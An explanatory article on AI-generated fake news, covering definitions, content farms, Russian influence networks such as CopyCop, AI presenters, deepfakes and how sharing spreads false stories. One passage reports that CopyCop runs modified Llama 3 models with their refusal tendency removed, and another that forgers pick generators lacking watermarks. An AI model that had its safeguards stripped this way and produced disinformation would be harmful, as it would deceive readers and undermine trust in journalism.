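# Fabricated News and Synthetic Media: How They Are Made, How They Spread, and What They Do to Trust in Journalism

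## What counts as fabricated news, and what AI changed

Fabricated news is content with no factual basis that its makers present as journalism and want people to believe. It may appear on a website that copies the look of a newspaper, in a forged television clip, or in a post with a broadcaster's logo in the corner. Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or substantially altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Fabricated news is much older than AI, and much synthetic media has nothing to do with news. The two overlap because software that writes fluent prose, clones a voice or renders a plausible photograph can also produce convincing fake news cheaply.

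Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The World Economic Forum ranked disinformation as the largest short-term threat to society in both 2024 and 2025, while some communication scholars regard AI as an ordinary technology and think commentators often overstate its role in disinformation. Von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025) reviewed both positions in *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and judged it too early to say which is right. The question is hard to settle partly because people use the same few words for quite different things.

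### Six meanings of "fake news"

People commonly call fabricated news "fake news", but scholars have also used the phrase for comedy, advertising and state television. In *Defining “Fake News”*, Tandoc, Lim and Ling (2018) collected 34 academic articles from 2003 to 2017 that used the phrase and found that it referred to six kinds of content, most often satire.

They then placed the six types on two scales. Facticity is the degree to which an item relies on facts. Immediate intention is the degree to which its author means to mislead the audience, regardless of any further aim, such as money or votes. The table shows where they placed each type and gives one of their examples of it.

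| Type | Factual basis | Intent to deceive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | High | Low | *The Daily Show*, a comedy programme that mocks real events from a newsreader's desk |
| Parody | Low | Low | *The Onion* naming the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un "sexiest man alive" |
| Fabrication | Low | High | A 2016 story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump |
| Manipulation | High | High | A picture of waves battering the Statue of Liberty during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which combined a disaster film with a real image of the storm |
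| Advertising | High | High | A 2014 feature on women in prison on the *New York Times* website, which promoted a television series |
| Propaganda | High | High | Reports on Russia's actions by the Russian state broadcaster Channel One |

Some of the examples fit their places badly. The Statue of Liberty picture has hardly more factual basis than the story about the Pope. The study behind the Channel One entry found that the broadcaster had published factually untrue stories. The prison feature carried a banner that labeled it a paid post, so whether it was meant to deceive is arguable. Tandoc and colleagues do describe both scales as continuous, and "high" and "low" are coarse readings of them. The typology is most useful for isolating the combination of low factual basis and high intent to deceive, which they found was what "fake news" had come to mean. They themselves do not consider satire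 fake news.

Readers can believe a story that its author meant as parody. China's *People's Daily* took *The Onion*'s item about Kim at face value and ran a 55-page photo spread on it. Tandoc and colleagues infer from the importance of belief that the audience helps to construct fake news, and that a lie nobody believes remains a work of fiction. This view is hard to apply, because nobody could classify an article until a survey had shown who believed it, and the same article would change type from one audience to the next. A definition based only on the content and its maker's purpose allows belief to be measured separately.

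*A Working Definition of Fake News* (Baptista and Gradim, 2022) lists twelve competing definitions, most of which require an intention to mislead. Two explicitly do not. One of these, by the philosophers Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken, counts a story as fake news if the people spreading it treat it as the product of standard journalistic practice when it is not. Those who keep the requirement have tended to assume that nobody writes a false news article by accident. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, have weakened that assumption. A site owner can have a model write hundreds of articles and publish them unread, neither knowing nor caring which are false. The definition by Jaster and Lanius already covers this case, since it includes material that people spread "in the manner of bullshit", a philosopher's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The site owner still wants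 readers to take the articles for reporting, so the invented ones are fabricated news.

### A genre and a label

Since the American presidential campaign of 2016, "fake news" has also been a term of abuse for news organisations. Egelhofer and Lecheler (2019), in *Fake news as a two-dimensional phenomenon*, therefore separate the fake news genre from the fake news label. To belong to the genre, an item must be low in facticity, be intended to deceive, and have a journalistic format, meaning a headline and body text, usually with a picture, or the equivalent in radio or video. These criteria exclude reporters' honest mistakes; satire and parody, whose makers expect the audience to see the joke; and native advertising, which imitates a news report but is mostly factual. But if an established outlet repeated falsehoods on the same topic over time and never corrected them, Egelhofer and Lecheler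 would accept that as possible evidence of intent.

Politicians use the label "fake news" to discredit outlets whose coverage they dislike, even when the coverage contains nothing false. Trump is the best-known example, and Egelhofer and Lecheler list a dozen other countries where politicians have done the same, including Austria, Cambodia, Egypt and Turkey. They distinguish this from legitimate criticism of the press, in which the critic names a standard and explains how the reporting fell short of it. In one experiment they cite, a "fake news" attack by Trump lowered trust in the media among his supporters and had no effect on people who disapproved of him. Politicians can now also dismiss an authentic recording as AI-generated, and researchers call the advantage they gain the liar's dividend.

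Because of this second use, some institutions have stopped using the phrase. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for policymakers, rejects it as inadequate and politicised, and instead classifies material by whether it is false and whether it is shared to cause harm. It defines misinformation as false content shared without intent to harm, disinformation as false content knowingly shared to cause harm, and malinformation as genuine material shared to cause harm, often by making private information public.

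Many researchers define disinformation by the intent to deceive rather than the intent to harm, so the term includes hoaxes made only for advertising money. "Misinformation" also has a broader sense that covers all false content. This sense is often more practical because readers can seldom tell whether the person who posted something knew it was false. Intent can also vary for a single item, since people may believe and share a story that someone else deliberately made up.

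### Synthetic and false are different properties

Whether AI made an item and whether the item is false are separate questions. An editor can illustrate an accurate article with a generated picture, and a synthetic voice can read a correct weather forecast. The term "deepfake" is narrower than "AI-generated" and covers only synthetic images, audio clips or videos that pass for real recordings of a person, place or event.

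False news can spread without AI. In 2016 a Twitter user with about 400 followers saw a line of buses in Austin, Texas, and assumed that they were carrying people to a protest against Trump. They were there for an unrelated conference. The user posted three photographs with a comment condemning the protesters, a follower copied the post to the discussion site Reddit, and people eventually shared it more than 370,000 times. Nobody had altered the photographs. Tandoc and colleagues, who recount the case, call this misappropriation and note that none of the 34 articles they reviewed had counted it as fake news. It also falls outside the usual meaning of disinformation, because the user seems to have made an honest mistake.

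Researchers now call this kind of deceptive footage, made without AI, a "cheapfake". Old footage in a new context can be slightly more credible than a deepfake on the same issue, according to experiments that von Sikorski and Hameleers review. Knowing whether an image came from AI or a camera is therefore not enough to judge whether the accompanying story or caption is true.

### From newspaper hoaxes to image generators

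In August 1835 the New York *Sun* ran a series of articles falsely reporting that the astronomer John Herschel had seen winged, human-like creatures on the Moon. American newspapers were using the term "fake news" by the 1890s, when sensational reporting was common. In 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio version of *The War of the Worlds* presented as live bulletins, with actors playing reporters and officials. An early study estimated that the broadcast frightened a million people, but later historians have disputed that figure. Welles meant it as entertainment, so it is closer to satire such as *The Onion* than to the *Sun*'s hoax.

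The fake-news sites of 2016 had a new source of income and did not need AI. Automated advertising services paid a website for every visit, whatever it published, and a story could reach visitors through Facebook without any editor choosing it. Sites took names such as "The Denver Guardian", made money from a burst of clicks, and disappeared. Some of their owners were in Macedonia and did not care who won the American election. By one estimate, users shared fabricated stories favouring Trump 30 million times on Facebook, and those favouring Hillary Clinton 8 million times. False stories about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizza restaurant led a man to fire an assault rifle inside, though nobody was hurt.

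Face-swapping software was developing at the same time. Rini (2020) explains in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that a program uses a large set of real recordings to build a model of someone's face or voice, then superimposes it on a recording of another person. University researchers demonstrated a real-time version for faces in 2016. The public learned of the technique in December 2017, when the journalist Samantha Cole reported that Reddit users were putting actresses' faces into pornography. One user, known as "deepfakes", gave away software for doing this on a home computer. The security firm Deeptrace counted 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, 96% of them pornographic.

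Early political uses were few and rather clumsy. In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a synthetic video of Trump urging Belgium to leave environmental treaties. The party said it had only wanted to start a conversation, but some commenters thought the video was real. Even in 2020, Rini wrote that the technology's output was not entirely convincing.

Face-swapping of this sort needed many recordings of one target and some patience with technical work. The generative AI systems that companies released to the public from 2022 need only a typed request. *Information Ecosystems and Democracy* (Mansell, Durach and colleagues, 2025) says manipulation tools became cheaper and more widely available with that release. During the 2024 Democratic primaries, an automated telephone call imitated President Joe Biden's voice.

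### What became cheap and what stayed scarce

A forger now needs much less expertise and money than before. Consider a hypothetical site that earns $5 from advertisers per thousand views. If a human writer charges $20 for an article, it must draw 4,000 views to break even. If a language model writes it for one cent, two views are enough. Hoaxes about a small-town council or a minor celebrity's illness, which would not have covered a writer's fee, can now make money, so the number of hoaxes rises as the cost of each one falls. This is part of the economics of AI content farms, websites that publish AI-written articles in bulk as though they were news.

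Producing a fabricated story in a second language used to require a second writer. A multilingual model can now produce the new version for about the price of the original. AI has improved the realism of fake voices, photographs and video more than that of text, because a competent person could always write a false article that read like a true one, while a good forgery in the other media used to take skill and equipment.

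Readers' attention has not increased. If the number of articles rises tenfold while readers spend the same time reading, the average article gets a tenth of the readers it had. A person or a system must also put each article in front of readers. The 2016 sites had this problem despite their impressive sharing figures. Egelhofer and Lecheler review web-traffic studies from the United States, France and Italy, which found that these sites had small audiences compared with established news sites and that visitors spent less time on them. If something other than a shortage of articles limited those audiences, cheaper articles will not enlarge them in proportion.

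AI can also help with distribution by running fake accounts and tailoring messages to particular groups. During Romania's 2024 presidential election, thousands of fake accounts spread coordinated stories on TikTok, Telegram and Discord. Von Sikorski and Hameleers think the speed and scale suggest that AI may have been involved, but call the direct evidence inconclusive. Such automation makes a story look popular, but its operators still need a platform to show the story to real users, and those users to pay attention to it.

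### A shared information environment

Concern about fabricated news extends beyond the people who believe a particular story. In European-Security's *Disinformation is one problem among many in the information environment*, the researcher Alicia Wanless defines an information environment as people, the means they use to process information, the outputs they create with those means, and the relationships among all three. People share such an environment to the extent that they can use the same sources and recordings to settle facts, even when they disagree. For example, two voters may accept the same unemployment figure but draw opposite conclusions from it.

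Hannah Arendt argued in *Truth and Politics* (1967) that no lasting human world could survive without people willing "to say what is". She considered freedom of opinion a farce unless people are guaranteed factual information and the facts themselves are not in dispute. Such facts are also fragile because they concern particular events, which later generations know only through witnesses and records.

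Rini argues that recordings make testimony more reliable. Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, which they have reason to trust partly because speakers who turn out to be lying or incompetent lose reputation. Recordings strengthen that check by correcting past testimony. In 1974 President Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up until a tape from the Oval Office showed otherwise, and he resigned within weeks. Recordings also influence what people say in the first place, because speakers know that a tape may surface. Rini calls these two functions together an "epistemic backstop" and considers the second more important. Convincing forgeries endanger both, because a speaker contradicted by a tape can call it fake, and speakers who expect that excuse to work have less reason to be careful.

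The backstop was never perfect, and Rini gives an example. Abraham Zapruder's film of the assassination of President John F. Kennedy in 1963 helped investigators reconcile conflicting eyewitness accounts. The journalist Max Holland later theorized that it also misled them, because they assumed it covered all three shots when the gunman had fired the first before Zapruder started filming. The resulting inconsistencies gave conspiracy theorists material. A recording can settle a dispute only if people also have reliable information about when and where someone made it and what it leaves out, and the photographs of the buses in Austin lacked that information.

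AI is not the only pressure on common sources. Mansell and colleagues treat false content as both a symptom and an amplifier of wider social changes, and complain that research on it often neglects established news media and the history of propaganda. They cite a 2024 survey in which 69% of respondents in Finland said they trusted the news most of the time, compared with 32% in the United States and 23% in Hungary. AI generators are available in all three countries, so their availability alone cannot explain differences of that size.

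The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), an international organisation, adds that AI is disrupting the economic conditions that sustain news production. This threatens the supply of shared sources even where nobody fabricates anything. Several years before the current AI generators existed, the Council of Europe identified the collapse of local journalism as an important reason disinformation succeeds.

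## How fabricated news is produced

People who use AI to fabricate news mostly produce five things: content farms, invented or copied news outlets, artificial presenters, synthetic footage of events, and cloned voices. These producers include marketing specialists, propagandists and social media users seeking views, and one operation often combines several of these methods. Many producers put a false claim alongside ordinary news, genuine footage or a familiar logo to make it look like journalism.

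### AI content farms

The owner of an AI content farm needs a web address, a page design that looks like a news site, and other people's articles. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) recounts how the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began receiving alerts in early 2024 for news sites he had never heard of, whose reporters did not exist. The owners had translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews into French, or used AI to paraphrase the work of real journalists. A faithful paraphrase of a true report is closer to plagiarism than to fabricated news. Other articles on these sites are made up, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication.

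Most of the owners Manach found are specialists in search engine optimisation, which means making web pages rank highly in search results. Some earn money by linking to other websites, because search engines treat incoming links as a sign of importance. Others try to get their articles into Google Discover, a feed of recommended reading, and earn advertising revenue from the visits.

Both businesses can operate without falsehood, but an invented story gives them something no competitor has. In October 2025 a content farm called "News 24" reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but the article carried advertisements from AT&T, Expedia and other large companies.

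An owner can also buy a reputation by acquiring an existing news site. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought failing news sites and turned them into AI content mills. The company stopped publishing, at least for a time, after the magazine Futurism investigated it.

The most widely cited count of content farms comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 of them by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and reported that the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Software from Pangram Labs looks for sites where AI appears to have written a substantial part of the content, and NewsGuard's analysts then review the results and remove false positives. To count as a content farm, a site must also fail to disclose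 its use of AI clearly and look to an average reader like the work of human journalists.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), NewsGuard's public tracker, adds a fourth condition, which is strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight before publication. The usual evidence is a chatbot's error message left in an article. A site whose editor checked every AI draft but never mentioned the AI could meet the other three conditions but not this one. The tracker covers sites in 16 languages, many of which have bland names such as "Times Business News" and publish dozens of articles a day.

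NewsGuard sells this information to advertisers, who can license the list or use it through their ad-buying software, and also markets its data to AI companies. It therefore has a commercial interest in the problem being large and growing. Outsiders who want to check the full list have to ask for it. The growth rate is also hard to interpret. The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026) gives NewsGuard's total five months earlier as 2,089, which implies an average of about 180 new sites a month over those five months. The pace may have picked up sharply, or the new software may be finding sites that already existed.

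Manach's work suggests that the total is too low. He has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, though his criteria may differ. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them, an average of more than 25 sites each. A fairly small group of people can therefore increase the number of sites by repeating a method that works.

### Invented and copied outlets

Influence operations use similar sites for political ends. NewsGuard attributes 358 of its 3,006 content farms, about 12%, to a pro-Russian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 and the cybersecurity company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites the network set up between January and September 2025. At least 141 posed as French news outlets, 94 targeted the German federal election and 35 posed as American outlets. A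 smaller group posed as a fact-checking organisation publishing in languages including Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian.

Recorded Future considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs CopyCop's sites with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU) and the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury have also linked the three, and both say that the GRU pays for Dougan's AI servers. So, unlike the owner of a content farm, CopyCop does not need its sites to make money.

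CopyCop's operators register web addresses in batches and have a language model rewrite articles from genuine outlets, which gives each site a stock of plausible news. Months may pass before the operators use a site to publish a forged story, which sympathetic influencers then spread on social media. The operators registered all 35 American sites on a single day in January 2025. By the time of Recorded Future's report, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or drawn any mention on social media, and the other 29 had published only rewritten news.

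In 2024, the network was already publishing more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Recorded Future (2024) found over 1,000 invented author profiles on 120 of its sites. Most of the articles were there to make the sites look established, so these numbers reflect that effort more than the amount of false news.

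The forged stories still involve a lot of human work. In March 2025 one site accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of paying journalists to write negative stories about Donald Trump, and cited a document whose presidential letterhead was almost certainly forged. The sites also cite one another as sources. In June 2025 a website posing as Armenia's Green Party accused the French nuclear company Orano of colluding with the American government to bury waste in an Armenian national park. The article cited "French media reports" and linked to another CopyCop site, "Courrier France 24".

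Dougan has publicly complained that Western AI models are poor at amplifying Russian news. Recorded Future believes that the operators instead use their own servers to run modified versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The modifications remove the model's tendency to refuse requests, but they can also make it worse at following instructions, which may explain some of the network's careless mistakes. One article included the model's disclaimer that it could not visit outside websites and that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Another, an "exclusive" about a coming Russian attack on Ukraine, ended with a note on the objective tone of the rewrite. Such remnants reveal that a site uses AI, but they are published only when the operator has not read the article.

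CopyCop occasionally copies a real outlet instead of inventing one. In July 2025 it registered a web address resembling that of a French television channel and put up a site imitating the public broadcaster France Télévisions. Two days later the site claimed that the French government had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to Ukraine's deputy prime minister. Such a copy benefits immediately from the broadcaster's reputation, which an invented outlet lacks, but the real broadcaster can disown it.

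Another Russian operation, Matryoshka, specialises in AI-generated videos that imitate reports from real organisations. NewsGuard's *Russia’s Latest Target* lists 75 victims besides NewsGuard itself, including the BBC, CNN and the FBI. Forgers can also mix real and false material within one clip. The Odessa Journal's *Russia has launched a stream of video fakes to polarize Estonian society* (2026) describes a 47-second video that began and ended with genuine clips from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. In between, the video claimed that European politicians were planning terrorist attacks in their own countries to blame Russia.

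Maitland and Lee (2025) analysed the false claims about the war in Ukraine that NewsGuard had debunked and found that Russia's covert influence operations overtook its state media as the largest source in 2025. Storm-1516 was the most prolific of these operations.

Invented outlets also come from outside Russia. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, investigated two networks of apparently inauthentic sites and their links to the companies Shanghai Haixun and SeaPRwire. Five sites in the Haixun network had names that suggested independent outlets in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey. The evidence for the companies' involvement was partly circumstantial.

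The makers of fabricated news sometimes cannot be identified. During the American midterm campaign, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on sites of unknown origin in competitive House races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ten sites each promoted one Democrat and belonged to a group of 37 that a security firm had identified. One of the ten, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, described itself as covering southwest Michigan but had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate. The stories may well have been accurate, but the makers had invented the newspaper and misled readers about its purpose.

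### AI news presenters

Viewers associate a person speaking to camera from behind a desk with journalism, and AI can now generate that person. China's state news agency Xinhua introduced an AI newsreader in 2018, but it was stilted and robotic. DW, the German international broadcaster, reports that tools such as Google's Veo now let people without media training make polished, broadcast-style videos for a few hundred euros. Almost the entire production can be automated. In NUS School of Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026), the computer scientist Anthony Tung describes a process in which a language model writes the script and other programs produce the voice, generate the video and edit the result.

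The best-documented recent case concerns Singapore and Malaysia. *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026), an investigation by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, found about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about the two countries, which had drawn more than 3 million views. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reports that CNA examined 30 TikTok accounts that had posted over 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. More than 98% of the videos were AI-generated or altered, almost all featured women, and nearly 90% made false or misleading claims.

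A typical script opened with a real event and then added something untrue. One video claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had gone to China and Indonesia to plead against a new shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port. The minister made no such trip. Others blamed Malaysia's supposedly slow development on policies that discriminate against its ethnic Chinese citizens. The makers reused scripts, voices and faces across accounts and posted at similar times, which made it seem that many people were independently discussing the same thing.

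That repetition also exposed them. A viewer who saw one clip might have noticed mismatched lip movements or a head that hardly moved, but comparing accounts gave stronger evidence, because half of them used the same audio tracks. Specialists who commented on the case recommended looking for this kind of coordination, since visual flaws are disappearing as generators improve. DW gives the example of an AI newscast with nonsense words such as "aiphaiteie" in its on-screen text. The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid told DW that advice to look for such flaws might be out of date within six months.

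Some fake correspondents are AI avatars of real journalists. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found 88 TikTok accounts that used such avatars to spread false stories about kidnapped children. An avatar of a journalist whom viewers recognise is more persuasive in the short run, but the real journalist can deny having made the report. Indicator separately documented 101 TikTok accounts that posed as news outlets and had a combined 5.5 million followers.

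### Synthetic footage of events

Natural disasters and wars create a sudden demand for pictures, often before any good ones exist. People can use AI generators to make fake ones within minutes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) includes fake pictures of two real disasters: a view of Hurricane Melissa from above and a supercar surrounded by flames during the Los Angeles fires. Another fake picture shows the Burj Khalifa tower in Dubai on fire.

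Fakes of this kind can depict identifiable victims. After floods struck parts of Tibet and Nepal in August 2026, several Singaporeans there could not be reached. Sun (2026) reported in *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods* that someone had posted AI-generated images of the missing people, which TikTok removed as misinformation.

In other cases the event itself is fictional. After the suspicious death of the Chinese actor Yu Menglong in September 2025, videos on TikTok showed mass anti-government rallies in China that never happened. Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent* traces them to an account called "Team Taiwan Value" and describes them as terrifyingly realistic. The most obvious sign that they were fake was the visible watermark that OpenAI's video generator Sora adds to its output. The only other signs were slightly distorted faces and meaningless Chinese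 characters.

Forgers can avoid that clue by choosing a different product. Smaller companies compete with the market leaders by cutting prices or leaving out safety measures such as watermarks, according to the BBC's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*. Some also allow videos of specific people, which OpenAI tries to prevent.

AI can alter a real picture as well as generate a new one. During the war with Iran in March 2026, an image circulated of an Iranian missile with a Farsi inscription dedicating it to the victims of "Epstein Island". According to Sadeghi and colleagues' tracker, NewsGuard exposed the image using a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. The search found the original from before the war, with no writing on the missile, and two AI detection tools supported the finding. A wholly generated image has no original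 to find, so fact-checkers have to rely on visible errors, detection software, or evidence that the event did not occur as shown.

### Cloned voices and invented statements

A forger can write a statement and use a voice clone to make a public figure appear to say it. Politicians and business leaders are convenient targets because hours of their speech are available online. The forger can pair the cloned voice with a real photograph or footage from an old interview, so a viewer who checks the face for errors may find none.

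*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* covers 112 items, 66 videos and 46 images. AI use was suspected in the sound of 40 of the videos (about 61%), in 21 of them in the sound alone and in 19 in the picture as well. In the other 26 videos, it was suspected only in the picture.

NewsGuard (2025) found an apparent network of 73 TikTok accounts that had posted thousands of deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announcing exorbitant taxes and authoritarian rules that did not exist. The accounts, with names such as "Albion News" and "BBB Uk News", had nearly a million followers in total, and some videos drew more than 500,000 views. NewsGuard concluded that the makers wanted engagement they could turn into money, which is possible because TikTok pays popular creators. Like the Macedonian site owners of 2016, they may have had no interest in politics.

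The speaker can also be someone the audience admires. CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) describes deepfakes in which Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, mixed praise for Singapore with falsehoods about it. These videos had more than a million views. A separate set of nearly 300 AI-generated videos, spread across over 30 YouTube channels, also targeted Singapore. Seven in ten attacked its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, with invented stories of political infighting. CNA reported millions of views for that set, though experts suggested automated traffic might account for them.

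CopyCop invents witnesses whom nobody has heard of. Recorded Future says it probably produced a deepfake in April 2025 in which a 16-year-old girl accused Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of sexual abuse. Pashinyan could easily have rebutted a fake confession, but an unknown accuser is harder to disprove because there is no real person to ask and no genuine speech to compare with the fake.

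### How AI compares with cheaper methods

Each of these products has an older equivalent that requires no AI. During the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, before capable generators were widely available, social media users put false headlines under CNN broadcasts and circulated fake screenshots of BBC reports. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found that one of the CNN images had come from a satirical website and lost its attribution as it spread. The table lists the five forms alongside their older equivalents.

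| AI form | Cheaper counterpart | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm | A site that copies articles or pays people to rewrite them | Many more articles, in more languages, for very little money |
| Invented or copied outlet | A borrowed logo and page design around a few false stories | Enough background articles and author profiles to look established |
| AI presenter | A false headline on a real broadcast | A complete bulletin without a studio or an actor |
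| Synthetic event footage | Old footage with a new caption | Pictures of events that nobody filmed |
| Cloned voice | An invented quotation or a fake screenshot of a post | A statement that viewers seem to hear for themselves |

Simple methods remain effective because a real photograph contains no generation errors. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a picture spread that supposedly showed him with a bag over his head beside a US soldier. The photograph was authentic, but it showed Saddam Hussein in 2003. Software that looks for signs of AI would have found none. The forger only had to write a false caption, since the bag hid the face that would have exposed it.

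Counts by fact-checkers suggest that AI is involved in a growing minority of false claims. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) publishes monthly figures from a network of fact-checking organisations. In October 2025, 210 of the network's 1,722 articles (12%) dealt with AI-generated content, a record at the time (EDMO, 2025). In December, the share was almost 16% (252 of 1,605), another record (EDMO, 2026).

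A worldwide sample gives higher figures. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI-generated or AI-manipulated content in 291 of 867 fact-checked claims (34%) in April 2026 and in 94 of 379 (25%) in May. The sample shrank by more than half, so the drop may have more to do with which claims were included than with what forgers did. Fact-checkers also choose what to investigate, and striking AI videos are attractive subjects.

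All these percentages include claims made only in text, and invented written claims were the most common type in both of ImageWhisperer's samples. AI's share of false pictures and videos alone is therefore probably higher than a quarter to a third, but AI may still not be the usual way to make them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) examined Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts, and sorted those about images and videos into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. Miscaptioned material was still the largest category for both images and videos. Notes about edited material had stayed fairly stable since 2023, while those about AI-generated material had risen steadily, and fastest for video.

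The increases coincided with the release of better or cheaper generators. Notes about AI images became more frequent after OpenAI added image generation to the free version of ChatGPT, and notes about AI videos jumped after Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out. Easier access is the obvious explanation, but users may also have become more alert to AI after each heavily publicised release and written notes about fakes they would previously have missed.

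## How fabricated news reaches people

Fabricated stories that find an audience mostly reach it through social media feeds. Some also reach people through AI assistants and search engines, which can retrieve a fabricated article and repeat its claims as an answer.

### Ranking, sharing and coordinated accounts

A platform typically shows a new post to a small number of users and records how they react. Its ranking system then estimates how likely other users are to like the post, share it, reply to it or keep watching, and places it higher in the feeds of those most likely to do so. Each reaction changes the estimate, so a post that does well early is shown to more people, while most posts don't spread beyond the first group. An account with hardly any followers can therefore reach a large audience. Users who reshare a post also pass it on to their own followers.

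Engagement is a poor guide to accuracy. People may share a fake because they believe it, find it funny or want to condemn it, and a system that counts shares does not distinguish between these reasons. Having many visible likes and reposts also makes a post seem more credible, whether or not it is accurate, according to research cited in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025).

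On X, verified accounts got more views than similar accounts but fewer likes and reposts. Drolsbach and colleagues think this may be because X's ranking system favours verified accounts. NewsGuard found that verified users had posted 74% of the most viral false or unsubstantiated claims about the Israel-Hamas war. But accounts with extra visibility probably also post a large share of the viral claims that are true, so this figure doesn't show that verified users are less truthful than others.

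Someone who controls many accounts can post the same story many times and supply the early reactions that help it rank higher. In 2026 NewsGuard identified 294 fake Threads accounts, set up as dating profiles, that it expected to push Taiwanese voters toward China. An earlier network of nearly 1,500 fake accounts on Facebook and X promoted the Indian government for three years before anyone exposed it.

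### Payment for attention

Automated advertising can fund any site that attracts readers. When someone opens a web page, software auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second. Bidders have usually specified the kind of person they want to reach rather than the site, so a brand can pay for a fabricated article without knowing it exists. In an early count, NewsGuard found advertisements from 141 brands on AI content farms. It also found 57 nonprofit and government organisations advertising on sites that carried misinformation, because they had not excluded those sites from their campaigns. In June 2026 it was still reporting that large brands were funding fake news.

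Social media platforms also pay creators directly, often from advertising revenue. During the Israel-Hamas war, X was sharing this revenue with people who posted false or misleading claims about the conflict. NewsGuard found advertisements from 86 major companies on viral X posts that made such claims.

These payments depend on views or engagement, so a maker of fabricated videos has a reason to post many versions and see which one the ranking system promotes. If each video costs almost nothing to make, a person who posts 200 may need only one or two to succeed. Advertisers can refuse to appear beside particular sites or posts, but somebody has to identify the sites first, and NewsGuard's tracker had grown to 3,749 content farms by its latest count.

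### A simple model of resharing

Researchers call the chain of shares that starts from one post a cascade. In the simplest model, each share causes R further shares on average. The original post causes R shares, those cause R × R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the expected total from 10 to 5, so a fairly small reduction in people's readiness to share halves the spread. The same reduction has much less effect when R is low, since going from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total only from 2 to about 1.7. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in principle the story can keep spreading until there is no one left to reach.

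These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely. If R is 0.9 and the number of shares each post or reshare directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, about 41% of posts get no shares at all. The standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. Because a few posts do extremely well by luck, one viral fake is weak evidence that its maker has found a reliable method.

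Real cascades differ from the model in several ways:

- People have very different audiences. A celebrity with a million followers can produce a large cascade in a single step, without any long chain of shares.
- R changes over time. It falls as the story gets old and as more of the people who would share it have already seen it, and platforms can lower it by demoting the post.
- Ranking systems show posts to people whom no share would have reached. Early success can also raise R, because the system then shows the post to more people.
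- A story can start in many places. If 50 fake accounts each post the same video and R is 0.9, the expected total is 500 instead of 10, even though nobody has become more willing to share it.

Measuring R is also difficult because platforms' data generally do not show which earlier share a user saw before sharing a post. Researchers either ignore this gap or infer which share led to which. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) inferred these chains in data from Twitter and Bluesky, and found that doing so significantly changed which users appeared influential.

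### What Twitter data showed before generative AI

The best-known study of how false news spreads, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), predates the current generators. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and collected that tweet's retweets. They classified each cascade as true, false or mixed based on the fact-checkers' verdicts, which agreed 95% to 98% of the time.

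False claims spread further than true ones on every measure. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people, which is the source of the popular claim that lies travel six times faster. False political claims spread the most. Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after Vosoughi and colleagues controlled for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verification.

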